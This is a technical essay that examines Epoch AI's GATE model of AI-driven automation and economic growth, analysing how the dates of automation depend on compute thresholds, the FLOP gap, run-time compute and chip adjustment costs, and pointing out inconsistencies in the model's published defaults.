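# How automation dates and growth rates in Epoch's GATE model depend on its inputs

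## What GATE is and what goes into a run

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates a world economy in which AI takes over human work task by task. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, released it in March 2025 with a technical paper, documentation and an interactive version (the "playground"). The online documentation lists 35 inputs that a user can set. The model then calculates year-by-year paths for world output, investment, computing power and the share of tasks that AI can do.

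Ege Erdil began the project and wrote the prototype. Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, refined the economics, and Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett were the other main contributors. The debate over AI's effect on economic growth had stalled. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes the divide between economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American GDP over ten years, and others who find growth above 30 per cent a year plausible. In the release announcement, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI hoped the model would make the debate more transparent by showing its key assumptions and letting anyone change them.

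Epoch calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. The best-known example, William Nordhaus's DICE, joins a model of economic growth to a simple model of carbon and temperature. Output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming damages output, so neither model can be solved without the other. GATE has the same circular structure, with computing in place of the climate. Its link between computing and automation follows Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Epoch put that link inside a growth model in which investment is itself a choice.

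### One simulated year

In the default run, the world begins 2025 with a gross world product (GWP) of $110 trillion a year, 3.6 billion workers, and $450 trillion of buildings, machines and other ordinary capital. Households consume some of the output, and the rest goes into ordinary capital, AI chips, research on better chips, or research on better algorithms.

At the start, a dollar spent on chips buys capacity for about 10^18 FLOP a year, based on the price and speed of NVIDIA's H100. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic.) Expanding capacity quickly makes each unit more expensive (the adjustment cost), and 30 per cent of the stock wears out every year. Research on chips increases the capacity that new spending buys but doesn't improve chips already installed, whereas research on algorithms immediately makes the whole stock more productive. Ben Golub, an economist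 who reviewed the model, singled out this difference as true to the industry. Effective compute, measured in eFLOP, is the stock of computing multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since the start of 2025.

Some of the year's effective compute trains AI and some runs existing AI. GATE models training as a single run that never stops, and each year's training compute adds to a total that starts at 5 × 10^25 eFLOP. Real laboratories train one model after another, but Epoch thinks this simplification makes little difference because training budgets have grown exponentially, so the latest additions make up most of the total.

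The size of that run largely determines which tasks are automatable, meaning within the ability of the best AI system, whatever it costs to run. A tenth of tasks are automatable at the outset, and the share stays there until the run reaches a certain size. It then rises with the logarithm of compute, reaching 100 per cent at the full-automation threshold, T, which is 10^36.5 eFLOP by default. An AI system can also go somewhat beyond its training by using more compute on each task. The inference multiplier caps this extra compute at a factor of 10^5. By default, two orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) of extra compute at run time replace one OOM of training compute, so the cap is worth two and a half OOMs of training.

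GATE converts the compute left for running AI into digital workers. A digital worker is the run-time compute needed to do as much of a task as one person, which ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks to 10^24 for the hardest. At the start, the world has about 10^28 eFLOP a year for running AI. Dividing that by the compute per worker (a calculation Epoch doesn't give) shows that it could do the work of ten trillion people on the easiest task, or ten thousand on the hardest, if AI could do that task at all. So a task can become automatable well before it makes sense to assign it to AI.

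People, meanwhile, move to the tasks that AI cannot do, by default without delay or retraining. GATE then combines human and digital work on all tasks into one quantity, the labour composite. How far plenty of one task makes up for scarcity of another depends on the substitution parameter, ρ. It is always negative in GATE, so scarce tasks hold back the total, and a lower value means a stronger bottleneck. Output is proportional to

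(labour composite)^0.65 × (ordinary capital)^0.35

so doubling both doubles output. More digital workers mean more output, more output means more to invest the following year, and the loop begins again.

### The planner

One imaginary decision-maker, the social planner, chooses every one of these splits. The planner's aim is to maximise households' lifetime welfare, which GATE measures by adding up, over all future years t,

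e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, β is the discount rate (how much less future consumption counts than present consumption) and g is population growth, by default 0.25 per cent a year. The last input, η, is risk aversion, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and therefore how willing the planner is to have them consume less now so that they can consume more later.

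The planner also has foresight that no real investor has. In the default run, it is certain that every task will become automatable once compute reaches T, and it chooses the whole decades-long path of investment at once. It therefore spends heavily on chips years before they earn much. About a fifth of world output goes to AI immediately, which Epoch AI lists among the model's unrealistic results.

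Epoch offers three optional add-ons to moderate this, all off by default. The first, an R&D wedge, makes the planner undervalue research, as firms do when others share its benefits. Its suggested value is 8, within a range of 2 to 20. The second makes the planner uncertain whether full automation is possible, though this uncertainty fades as automation proceeds. The third keeps workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs.

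### What comes out, and how Epoch reads it

A run yields dates and growth rates. The dates are the onset, when the automatable share first rises above its initial level, and the year in which every task becomes automatable. The growth rates are those of GWP while automation is under way and after it is complete. It is useful to consider dates and growth rates separately because an input can change one substantially and have little effect on the other. For example, the world might take ten years or thirty to reach T, and the economy could be growing at about the same rate at that point in either case.

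The growth rates after automation deserve the least trust. Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that GATE is likely to make poor predictions close to and after full automation. It gives the example of spending on training, which drops to zero in the model once all tasks can be automated, because training is valuable mainly for widening the set of automatable tasks. In reality, more training may still be worthwhile if there is valuable work that humans can't do.

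Epoch calls GATE's outputs "conditional forecasts", meaning what would follow if the equations and inputs were right, and does not present any of them as its own forecast. It recommends GATE for studying the broad, qualitative dynamics of automation and describes the numbers as much more uncertain and unreliable. This is partly because the model leaves out technological progress other than AI, which makes its growth too slow, and assumes that software without a body can replace people in every job, which makes growth too fast. The solver can also fail to find the best path, so Epoch advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and see whether the output jumps.

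### Defaults and ranges

Some defaults rest on measurement, and others are little better than informed guesses. T comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, which used "biological anchors" such as the human brain and evolution to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI. Epoch based the run-time compute for the hardest tasks on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year, and added an OOM or two because brains are so efficient. The trade-off between training and run-time compute comes from 2023 work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch.

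The FLOP gap is the distance in OOMs between the compute at which further tasks start to become automatable and T. The FLOP gap fraction is that gap divided by the distance in OOMs from the largest training run at the start of the simulation to T. With its default value, Epoch in effect assumes that further tasks start to become automatable after roughly another decade of growth in compute. Epoch acknowledges that it has only weak evidence for the fraction.

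| Input | Default | Range | Basis for the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-automation threshold (T) | 10^36.5 eFLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's biological anchors |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Epoch's judgement, from a decade of compute growth |
| Initial automated share of tasks | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | Spending on computing as a share of GWP; estimates of past automation |
| Inference multiplier | 10^5 | 10^3 to 10^7 | Villalobos and Atkinson |
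| Run-time OOMs that replace one OOM of training | 2 | 1 to 4 | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Run-time compute per digital worker, easiest task | 10^15 FLOP a year | 10^13 to 10^17 | Early character-recognition networks |
| Rise in that cost from easiest to hardest task | 9 OOMs | 7 to 11 | Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, adjusted upwards |
| Substitution parameter (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Published estimates of substitution between capital and labour |
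| Discount rate | 5% a year | 3% to 7% | Rates in use in developed countries |
| Risk aversion | 1.45 | 1 to 6 | Studies of how households spread consumption over time |
| Chip adjustment cost, exponent | 4 | 3 to 5 | Epoch's judgement; ordinary capital has 2 |
| Chip adjustment cost, timescale | 2 years | 1 to 4 | Building times of 635 chip plants |
| Hardware research returns | 5.2 | Estimates of 4.3 to 7.1 | Davidson, from data on graphics chips, 2006–2022 |
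| Software research returns | 1.25 | Estimates of 0.5 to 3 | Studies of several kinds of software, including computer chess |
| Hardware efficiency ceiling | 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar | 10^21 to 10^25 | Energy limits of present chip technology |
| Software efficiency ceiling | 10^4 times the 2025 level | 50 to 10^8 (paper); 100 to 10^12 (documentation) | Several rough arguments |
| Heat limit on computing | 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year | 8.6 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^41 | Best possible chips running on 1% of Earth's yearly energy budget |

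The technical paper gives inconsistent values for several defaults. The FLOP gap fraction is 0.55 in one place and 0.52 in another, the software ceiling is 10^4 in a table and 10^5 in the explanation, and yearly spending on software research is either $5 billion or $10 billion. There is also an error in the table's values for λ, an exponent that partly determines the research returns and sets how much faster efficiency improves when research spending rises. For software, the table lists a default of 0.0625 and a range of 0.14 to 1. The default is outside the range, so 0.0625 and 0.14 have evidently been swapped. The paper's explanation supports a default of 0.14.

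The documentation resolves all four, using 55 per cent, 10^4, $5 billion and 0.14. Two small inconsistencies remain. Risk aversion is 1.45 in the list but 1.5 in the explanation, and the averaging that should yield ρ = −0.65 actually gives −0.69.

The research returns contain a larger discrepancy. Epoch defines these returns as λ/φ, where φ measures how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises. The ratio is the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from each 1% increase in research spending, when efficiency is well below its ceiling. Epoch's intended values are 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The paper calculates φ by dividing a λ of 0.4 by those figures, but then lowers λ to 0.14, to allow for researchers becoming more expensive as spending rises, without lowering φ to match. Its printed defaults for φ, 0.0769 for hardware and 0.32 for software, therefore imply returns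 of about 1.8 and 0.44.

For software, this moves returns across the threshold of 1. According to Epoch, efficiency growth can accelerate if returns stay above 1, but progress slows if they are below 1, even while investment rises. The documentation lists the ratios themselves as inputs, so the playground probably uses 5.2 and 1.25, but anyone who rebuilds GATE from the paper's tables will get a model with slower progress.

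Two other differences look like revisions, although the documentation is undated. One is the range of the software ceiling in the table above. The other is the effect of the R&D wedge. In the paper's description of the solver, the wedge makes the planner undervalue research and invest too little in it, but the research the planner does fund has its full effect. In the documentation, the wedge also reduces the true returns to research, and Epoch calls the result "quite conservative".

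### Two ways of testing an input

The playground makes it easy to change one input, leave the others at their defaults, and see how far the result moves. This test is quick and the answer is easy to read, but it covers only cases where all but one input is at its default. For instance, research returns and the software ceiling interact, since a high ceiling matters most when research is fast enough to approach it. Varying the ceiling alone shows its effect only at the default research returns.

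A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their ranges and measures how much of the output's spread each one explains. To find T's share, the analysis fixes T at some value, averages the date of full automation over every combination of the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of T. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance of the date, is the share that T explains by itself. A second measure also counts T's part in combined effects, such as that of research returns and the ceiling. RAND, the American policy institute, ran Monte Carlo simulations (many runs on randomly drawn values) of a different growth model of AI for 2025 to 2045. These produce a spread of outcomes, which a global sensitivity analysis would then divide among the inputs.

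In its FAQ, Epoch AI informally ranks the inputs that matter most. T and the FLOP gap fraction, which together determine how compute turns into automatable tasks, come first. The returns to hardware and software research, which determine how expensive it is to scale up effective compute, come next. The ranking is based on the builders' experience of using the model, and Epoch says it plans to publish a sensitivity analysis. The ranking does not separate effects on automation dates from effects on growth rates, and it omits ρ, the input that governs bottlenecks.

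Any ranking of the inputs, formal or not, depends on how wide their ranges are. Suppose that each OOM of T delayed full automation by one year, and each OOM of some other input delayed it by three. The other input would matter three times as much per OOM. But the range of T covers eight OOMs, so if the other input's range covered only one, T would account for eight years of uncertainty and the other input for three. The ranges in the table were also set in different ways. The range for T follows the spread of Cotra's distribution, while many of the others extend a factor of two or ten on either side of a guess. When the range of the software ceiling changed from 50–10^8 to 100–10^12, it grew from about six OOMs to ten. A global analysis over the new range could rank the ceiling higher than before, even though the model's equations were the same.

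## The compute needed for full automation and the spread of task thresholds

GATE contains no list of jobs. It treats all the work in the economy, physical as well as cognitive, as a line that runs from the easiest task to the hardest, and one equation determines how far along that line the best AI system can get. It is equation 13 in Epoch AI's technical paper. Let C be the size of the training run, adjusted for extra run-time compute, let Δ be the FLOP gap in OOMs, and let f₀ be the initial automated share of tasks. With logarithms to base 10, the automatable share is

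- f₀, if C is at most T/10^Δ
- f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log(T/10^Δ)) / Δ, if C is between T/10^Δ and T
- 1, if C is above T

The onset, T/10^Δ, lies Δ OOMs below T. Below the onset, a larger training run makes no new tasks automatable. Between the onset and T, each additional OOM makes the same number of new tasks automatable, until all tasks are automatable at T. Growing the run from 10^31 to 10^32 eFLOP therefore adds as many tasks as growing it from 10^35 to 10^36, although the latter takes ten thousand times as much compute.

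Equivalently, the equation gives every task a threshold, the amount of compute at which it becomes automatable. A tenth of tasks are already automatable at the start of 2025. The thresholds of the other nine-tenths are evenly spaced, in OOMs, between the onset and T, so T is the threshold of the hardest task.

Epoch AI spaced the task thresholds evenly for tractability and notes that the model could work with any other curve. The spacing affects how informative the date of full automation is. With the default inputs, automating the last tenth of tasks takes only 0.7 OOMs of extra compute. If a few tasks were far harder than the rest, the economy could be almost fully automatable many OOMs before compute reached T, and most of the change would happen long before the date of full automation.

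Models of this kind commonly make the more basic assumption that more training compute lets AI do harder tasks. Davidson makes it, as do Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Much of Epoch's evidence comes from scaling laws, which predict the performance of AI systems quite well from the resources used to train them. But performance on a training objective isn't the same as the ability to do a job. Epoch AI also concedes that effective compute combines algorithms that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities with algorithms that create new ones. Tasks could therefore be automated earlier or later than GATE predicts.

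### The default case

The largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25 eFLOP, or 10^25.7. T is 10^36.5, which is 10.8 OOMs higher. The FLOP gap fraction of 0.55 makes the gap 5.9 OOMs, so the onset is at about 10^30.6 eFLOP.

The training run itself doesn't have to reach that level, because equation 13 uses an adjusted figure, C. GATE calculates C by multiplying the training run by ι^(1/m), where ι is the inference multiplier and m is the number of run-time OOMs that replace one OOM of training. With defaults of 10^5 and 2, this adds 2.5 OOMs. The full adjustment applies from the first day and stays fixed, so C starts at 10^28.2 instead of 10^25.7.

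Training compute must therefore grow by 2.4 OOMs, or about 230-fold, to reach the onset. It must grow by 8.3 OOMs, or 200 million-fold, to make every task automatable. In between, each OOM adds 15 percentage points to the automatable share, which passes one half after 5.0 OOMs. (Epoch doesn't publish these distances. They follow from its formulas and defaults, as do the other distances below.)

When training has grown by 8.3 OOMs, the hardest task can be automated only with 10^5 times the run-time compute it would need if training had grown by the full 10.8 OOMs and reached T on its own.

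Two formulas cover all the cases that follow. With C₀ for the largest run at the start,

- OOMs to full automatability = log T − log C₀ − (log ι)/m
- OOMs to onset = (1 − FLOP gap fraction) × (log T − log C₀) − (log ι)/m

Converting these distances in compute into dates requires a growth rate. If, for illustration, training compute grows by one OOM a year, the onset comes in spring 2027 and full automatability in spring 2033. At half an OOM a year, the dates are 2029 and 2041. In GATE, training compute doesn't grow at a fixed rate, because the planner chooses how much to invest each year and supply limits affect how much compute that investment buys.

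### Changing one input at a time

The table shows how far training compute must grow when one input moves to the end of its range and the others stay at their defaults. "Passed" means the world is already beyond the onset when the simulation starts.

| Input changed | Value | OOMs to onset | OOMs to full automatability | Percentage points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (defaults) | | 2.4 | 8.3 | 15 |
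| T | 10^33 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 22 |
| T | 10^41 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 11 |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.4 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 21 |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.8 | passed by 0.3 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Run-time OOMs per OOM of training (m) | 1 | passed by 0.1 | 5.8 | 15 |
| Run-time OOMs per OOM of training (m) | 4 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 15 |
| Inference multiplier | 10^3 | 3.4 | 9.3 | 15 |
| Inference multiplier | 10^7 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| Largest run at the start | 2 × 10^25 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 15 |
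| Largest run at the start | 2 × 10^26 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Initial automated share | 0.05 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 16 |
| Initial automated share | 0.2 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 13 |

T has by far the largest effect on the distance to full automatability. Each OOM of T adds one OOM to that distance, so at one OOM a year, T's eight-OOM range puts full automatability anywhere from late 2029 to late 2037. The onset moves less than half as far, because each OOM of T also widens the FLOP gap by 0.55 OOMs.

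By contrast, changing the FLOP gap fraction can move the onset of automation from 4.0 OOMs away to slightly before the start of the simulation, but it does not move the full-automation point. Milestones in between move by intermediate amounts. Half of all tasks become automatable after 3.5 OOMs if the fraction is 0.8 and after 5.9 OOMs if it is 0.4. Varying T over its range moves the same milestone from 2.6 to 8.1 OOMs.

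When the fraction is above about 0.77, the onset falls before the starting point, so equation 13 makes more tasks automatable on the first day than the user specified. At 0.8, the simulation begins with 14 per cent of tasks automatable even though the initial share is set to 10 per cent. Epoch AI chose 10 per cent to make computing's share of output in the model match its actual share of world output, and a run with a high fraction does not start with that match.

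The two inference inputs matter more than their obscurity in the playground suggests. If one OOM of run-time compute could replace one OOM of training (m = 1), the head start would double to 5 OOMs and full automatability would be only 5.8 OOMs away. If replacing one OOM of training took four OOMs of run-time compute (m = 4), the head start would shrink to 1.25 OOMs. The first case has better support, because the evidence Epoch AI cites in the body of the paper puts m between 1 and 2, although the permitted range goes up to 4. The default of m = 2 is therefore at the pessimistic end of the cited evidence, and only values above that range would lengthen the distance.

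The default multiplier of 10^5 has two parts. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that developers can reduce training compute by using 2 to 6 OOMs more compute at run time, depending on the task, and Epoch takes 4 as its central figure. It adds one more OOM for giving up overtraining, which means training a model for longer than would otherwise be efficient so that it takes less compute to run. Adding that OOM to 2 and 6 gives the range of 10^3 to 10^7. Elsewhere in the paper, Epoch says that most individual techniques shift only one or two OOMs between training and run time, so the default assumes that developers can combine several of them.

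The size of the largest training run at the start has a small effect. Epoch sets the onset of automation at a fraction of the distance from that run to T, so a larger starting run also raises the onset. If the starting run is one OOM larger, the onset rises by 0.55 OOMs and is therefore only 0.45 OOMs closer. This rise is an artifact of the setup, because training a bigger model doesn't make any real task harder. Anyone who updates the starting run to a more recent figure should therefore recalculate the fraction as well.

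### Changing several inputs together

Varying the inference inputs one at a time understates their combined effect, because GATE calculates the head start by dividing the multiplier, in OOMs, by m. With m at 1 and a multiplier of 10^7, the head start is 7 OOMs. Full automatability is then 3.8 OOMs away, and 42 per cent of tasks are automatable on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with the world of January 2025. With m at 4 and a multiplier of 10^3, the head start is only 0.75 OOMs, and full automatability is 10.1 OOMs away. Changing only one of the inputs keeps this distance between 5.8 and 9.6 OOMs.

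T and the FLOP gap fraction also interact, but only in their effect on the onset. Raising the fraction by 0.1 brings the onset 0.7 OOMs closer if T is 10^33 and 1.5 OOMs closer if T is 10^41. If T is 10^41 and the fraction is 0.4, the onset is 6.7 OOMs away, much farther than any onset in the table.

The formulas for these distances are simple enough to do a global sensitivity analysis by hand. If each input is equally likely to take any value in its range, with T, the multiplier and the starting run measured in OOMs, then T accounts for about 80 per cent of the variance in the distance to full automatability. The slope m accounts for 14 per cent, the multiplier for 4 per cent, the starting run for 1 per cent and the FLOP gap fraction for none.

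The order changes for the distance to onset, which is negative if the world has already passed the onset. The fraction accounts for 43 per cent, m for 24 per cent, T for 22 per cent and the multiplier for 7 per cent. So T dominates the end of the transition, but the beginning depends on several inputs, and the two that describe run-time compute together matter more than T.

If T's range were five OOMs wide instead of eight, its share of the variance in the distance to full automatability would fall from 80 to about 61 per cent, still the largest share. But these are shares of a distance in compute, so a full analysis of dates would also have to include everything that determines how quickly the world covers that distance.

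### Where the FLOP gap fraction starts

All the onset figures above depend on an assumption about the starting point used to calculate the FLOP gap fraction. In its documentation, Epoch AI divides the FLOP gap by the distance from "initial training compute" to T. The natural reading of that phrase is the largest run before the adjustment for run-time compute, 10^25.7 eFLOP, which the table uses. But equation 13 applies to adjusted compute, which starts at 10^28.2. If the fraction were also measured from there, the gap would be 4.6 OOMs instead of 5.9, and the onset would be 3.7 OOMs away instead of 2.4. The full-automation point would be the same.

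Epoch's reasons for its values don't fit the formulas well. It based the default of 0.55 on a decade of compute growth, which amounts to 5 OOMs. The onset would be about that far away without the inference multiplier, but the multiplier supplies 2.5 OOMs, so the onset comes after 2.4 OOMs of growth, or less than five years at the same pace. Epoch chose 0.8, the upper end of the range, to represent a world in which the automatable share begins to rise after 2 more OOMs, but the formula makes it rise before the simulation starts.

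This looks like a sizeable oversight in how Epoch translated its judgement into a number. Putting the onset 5 OOMs away with the default multiplier would require a fraction of about 0.31, below the permitted range of 0.4 to 0.8. A user who shares Epoch's view that automation is a decade away would need a lower value than the playground recommends.

The starting point of the gap is also ambiguous. Epoch AI's written definition starts the gap at the point where more compute leads to more automation, but its formula for the fraction starts it at the compute needed for 20 per cent of tasks. The definitions agree only if the initial automated share is 20 per cent, and the default is 10 per cent. If the formula were right, the gap in equation 13 would be 6.7 OOMs and the onset would be 1.6 OOMs away.

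The 20 per cent figure comes from Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), which defines the gap as the distance between the training requirements for AGI and those for an AI that can readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. This figure has no obvious equivalent in GATE, which has its own starting share and includes physical tasks. Depending on the definitions used, the default onset could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.7 OOMs away, but the distance to full automatability is the same under all of them.

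### What a test of T keeps constant

In the playground, users set the FLOP gap as a fraction, so changing T alone also changes the gap. Raising T from 10^33 to 10^41 widens the gap from 4.0 to 8.4 OOMs. Moving the fraction across its full range has almost the same effect, widening the gap from 4.3 to 8.6 OOMs. Varying T in the playground therefore changes both how much compute the hardest task needs and how widely the other tasks are spread below it.

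If the gap instead stays at 5.9 OOMs while T changes, the onset shifts by as many OOMs as T does, and the share of automatable tasks rises by 15 percentage points per OOM in every case. With T at 10^41, the onset is 6.9 OOMs away, compared with 4.4 when the fraction stays constant. With T at 10^33, the model starts 1.1 OOMs past the onset, with 27 per cent of tasks already automatable.

It is also possible to keep the onset where it is and let the gap absorb the whole change.

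| Kept constant | OOMs to onset, T = 10^33 | OOMs to onset, T = 10^41 | FLOP gap in OOMs (low T, high T) | Percentage points per OOM (low T, high T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP gap fraction (0.55) | 0.8 | 4.4 | 4.0, 8.4 | 22, 11 |
| FLOP gap (5.9 OOMs) | passed by 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.9, 5.9 | 15, 15 |
| Onset (10^30.6 eFLOP) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4, 10.4 | 37, 9 |

Which test is right depends on why T is uncertain. If we are unsure how much compute any given ability requires, every threshold should move together, and the gap in OOMs should stay constant. If we have a fairly good idea of when AI will start to take on more tasks but no idea how hard the last ones are, the onset should stay fixed. Keeping the fraction constant is a compromise between the two. It stops the onset from falling far behind the starting point when T is low, but nothing about AI suggests that the thresholds scale in that proportion.

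The other tests are awkward because they require fractions outside the recommended range. To keep the gap at 5.9 OOMs, a user must raise the fraction to 0.81 when T is 10^33 and lower it to 0.39 when T is 10^41, both just outside it. Keeping the onset constant requires a fraction of 0.33 when T is 10^33. Epoch AI warns against leaving the range because too small a gap can make automation jumpy and too large a gap can make it stagnate.

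In every version of the test, the planner knows T from the first day, even with Epoch's uncertainty add-on. The add-on gives the planner several possible automation curves. One is the true curve, and the others follow it up to a point and then level off at a lower share of tasks. None of them uses a different value of T, so the planner is never unsure whether T is 10^34 or 10^39. When a user raises T, the planner accounts for the later payoff at once and can revise its whole investment path. The automation date therefore needn't move by the same number of years for each order of magnitude added to T, and a world that learned T only gradually would probably behave differently.

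### Speed and date

Epoch AI writes that the FLOP gap "primarily" governs the speed of automation. We can check how far this is true by splitting speed into two factors. The yearly rise in the automatable share, in percentage points, equals the points gained per OOM multiplied by the OOMs gained per year.

The FLOP gap almost entirely determines the points per OOM, because the only other input in equation 13 that affects them, the initial automated share, has little influence. But varying the gap fraction across its whole range changes the points per OOM only by a factor of two, from 21 to 10. Doubling the growth rate of compute from half an OOM a year to one would change the speed of automation by as much. The gap is therefore the primary influence on speed only if compute growth varies by less than a factor of two between the runs being compared, which equation 13 doesn't determine.

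Transitions of different speeds can also end at the same time. With T at its default and growth at one OOM a year, a fraction of 0.4 gives an abrupt transition that starts at the end of 2028 and takes a little over four years, while a fraction of 0.8 gives a gradual one that is under way from the first day. Both end in the spring of 2033. With T constant, a larger gap means that the first new tasks are automated with less compute. Epoch says that a larger gap requires much more compute before automation really accelerates, which is true only if the onset stays constant and T rises.

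The fixed growth rate leaves out an indirect effect of the FLOP gap on the date of full automation. When training compute has grown by 4.0 OOMs, AI can already do 55 per cent of tasks in the world where the fraction is 0.8, while the automatable share is only just starting to rise from 10 per cent in the world where it is 0.4. If AI is cheap enough to run on many of those tasks, output is higher in the world with the wider gap, and the planner has more to spend on chips and research. That world could then cover the remaining 4.3 OOMs sooner and reach full automation earlier.

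The size of this effect depends on how much output rises, which in turn depends on bottlenecks between tasks. The logarithmic scale limits the effect. If the planner spends a constant share of output on AI, doubling output adds only 0.3 OOMs to the yearly budget, and adding a full OOM requires a tenfold increase. Adjustment costs also absorb part of the extra money.

Other parts of the model work in the opposite direction. Compute that runs digital workers can't be used to train the next system, so there is more reason to divert compute from training when many tasks can be automated. Each order of magnitude of training compute also automates fewer additional tasks when the gap is wide, which weakens the incentive to invest in training. The planner also foresees the whole transition, so it can cut consumption and invest long before automation raises output. The equations alone don't determine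 the net effect, but the extra output is a good reason to expect a wider gap to bring full automation somewhat sooner.

Partial automation affects research more directly in Davidson's model than in GATE. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, AI systems take over tasks in hardware and software research before they can do everything else, so a wide FLOP gap speeds up the research itself. GATE measures research only by the money spent on it, so an AI system that can do half of a chip designer's work helps only by making the economy richer. The FLOP gap therefore affects the date of full automation in one fewer way in GATE than in Davidson's model, where the concept comes from.

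## Limits on the supply of compute

With the default inputs, training compute has to grow 200 million-fold before every task can be automated, so the date of full automation depends on how quickly the world can produce that much compute. The training run takes about 10^34 eFLOP, which is two and a half orders of magnitude below T because extra run-time compute supplies the rest. A dollar initially buys 10^18 FLOP a year, so enough chips to complete the run within a year would cost $10 quadrillion, or about 90 times world output. (Epoch doesn't publish this figure or most of the calculated figures below, which follow from its formulas and defaults.) This understates the cost because it covers only the chips, and Epoch AI notes that large clusters also need cooling, power, fast connections and specialised staff.

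No amount of saving could pay for this run, so efficiency has to improve. If a dollar bought ten times as much compute and algorithms were a hundred times as efficient, it would cost $10 trillion, about 9 per cent of world output.

Effective compute can therefore grow through more chips, better chips or better algorithms. If C is the stock of effective compute, its yearly change is

C × (growth rate of software efficiency) − 0.3 × C + (capacity of new chips) × (software efficiency)

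Software progress makes the whole stock of chips more effective at once, while hardware progress improves only newly added chips. Because 30 per cent of the stock wears out every year, half of the old chips are gone after a little over two years, so the effect of hardware progress lags behind that of software progress by a few years and then catches up.

The default of 30 per cent is a breakdown rate for one supercomputer of the 2010s, Titan. It comes from a study of 18,688 graphics chips in that machine, and the chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Many of the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. Epoch also cites obsolescence, but an outdated chip that still runs performs as many operations as it did when new, and GATE accounts for better chips separately.

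### The cost of expanding quickly

Let x be the capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, χ the exponent of the adjustment cost and a its timescale in years. Let Q be the stock in FLOP a year and H the hardware efficiency, so that Q/H is what the whole stock would cost at the plain price. Equation 7 of the technical paper then gives the cost of the expansion as

(Q/H) × ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χa)

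Dividing by the plain price of the new capacity, x × Q/H, gives the multiple of the plain price that the planner actually pays.

| Exponent (χ) | Timescale (a) | Adding 30% of the stock | Adding 100% | Adding 300% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (default) | 2 years (default) | 2.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 2 years | 1.7 | 4.3 | 19 |
| 5 | 2 years | 3.2 | 24 | 560 |
| 4 | 1 year | 1.5 | 3.75 | 21 |
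| 4 | 4 years | 4.7 | 39 | 595 |
| 3 | 1 year | 1.3 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 years | 8.4 | 156 | 6,188 |

At GATE's default settings, replacing only the chips that wear out costs 2.3 times the plain price. Doubling the stock of chips in a year costs 10 times the plain price, and quadrupling it costs 100 times.

Ignoring wear, quadrupling the stock in one year costs ten times as much as doubling it two years in a row, because the second doubling starts from a larger base. A planner who knows that automation is coming therefore has a strong reason to start buying chips early.

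The automation date depends on how much capacity a given budget buys, which varies much less than the price multiples do. At the defaults, a budget of 20 times the plain price of the whole stock adds 128 per cent of the stock in a year. With the same budget, raising the timescale from 1 year to 4 reduces the addition from 200 per cent to 81 per cent, and raising the exponent from 3 to 5 reduces it from 197 per cent to 94 per cent. A tenfold difference in the price multiple therefore becomes a difference of about two and a half times in the number of chips added.

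By the same arithmetic, the capacity added in a year rises roughly with the fourth root of spending for very large expansions at the default exponent, so ten times the money buys only about 1.8 times the chips.

Epoch AI's example of the timescale doesn't match its formula. Epoch says that with quadratic costs and a one-year timescale, investing 100 per cent of the current stock in a year loses about 70 per cent of the money to adjustment costs. Under equation 7, that investment adds 73 per cent of the current stock, so the loss is 27 per cent. Epoch has probably confused the share lost with the share that adds to the stock. The error affects only the explanation, but a user who relies on it to set the timescale will think adjustment costs are much higher than they are.

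A larger starting stock of compute makes new capacity much cheaper in GATE. The model begins with 10^28 eFLOP a year for running AI, worth $10 billion at the plain price, while Epoch estimates that spending on compute in 2024 was about $200 billion. If the 10^28 is essentially the whole stock, as it seems to be, then spending at the 2024 rate already counts as a very fast expansion, and $200 billion buys about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year of new capacity. With a starting stock of 10^29, the top of Epoch's range, the same money would buy four times as much. Epoch's sources point to 10^29 or more for the world's total computing, but Epoch reduced this by a factor of ten because not all of it could go to AI.

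GATE probably also understates the benefit of better chips. The formula measures an expansion in FLOP, so adding one chip that is twice as fast counts the same as adding two chips. Suppose the planner's budget adds 30 per cent of the stock each year, and chips then become twice as fast for the same price. The budget now adds 43 per cent instead of 60, because the larger addition incurs a higher adjustment cost. But that cost is supposed to represent the difficulty of building chip plants, data centres and lithography machines, and a plant that switches to a faster design needn't double in size.

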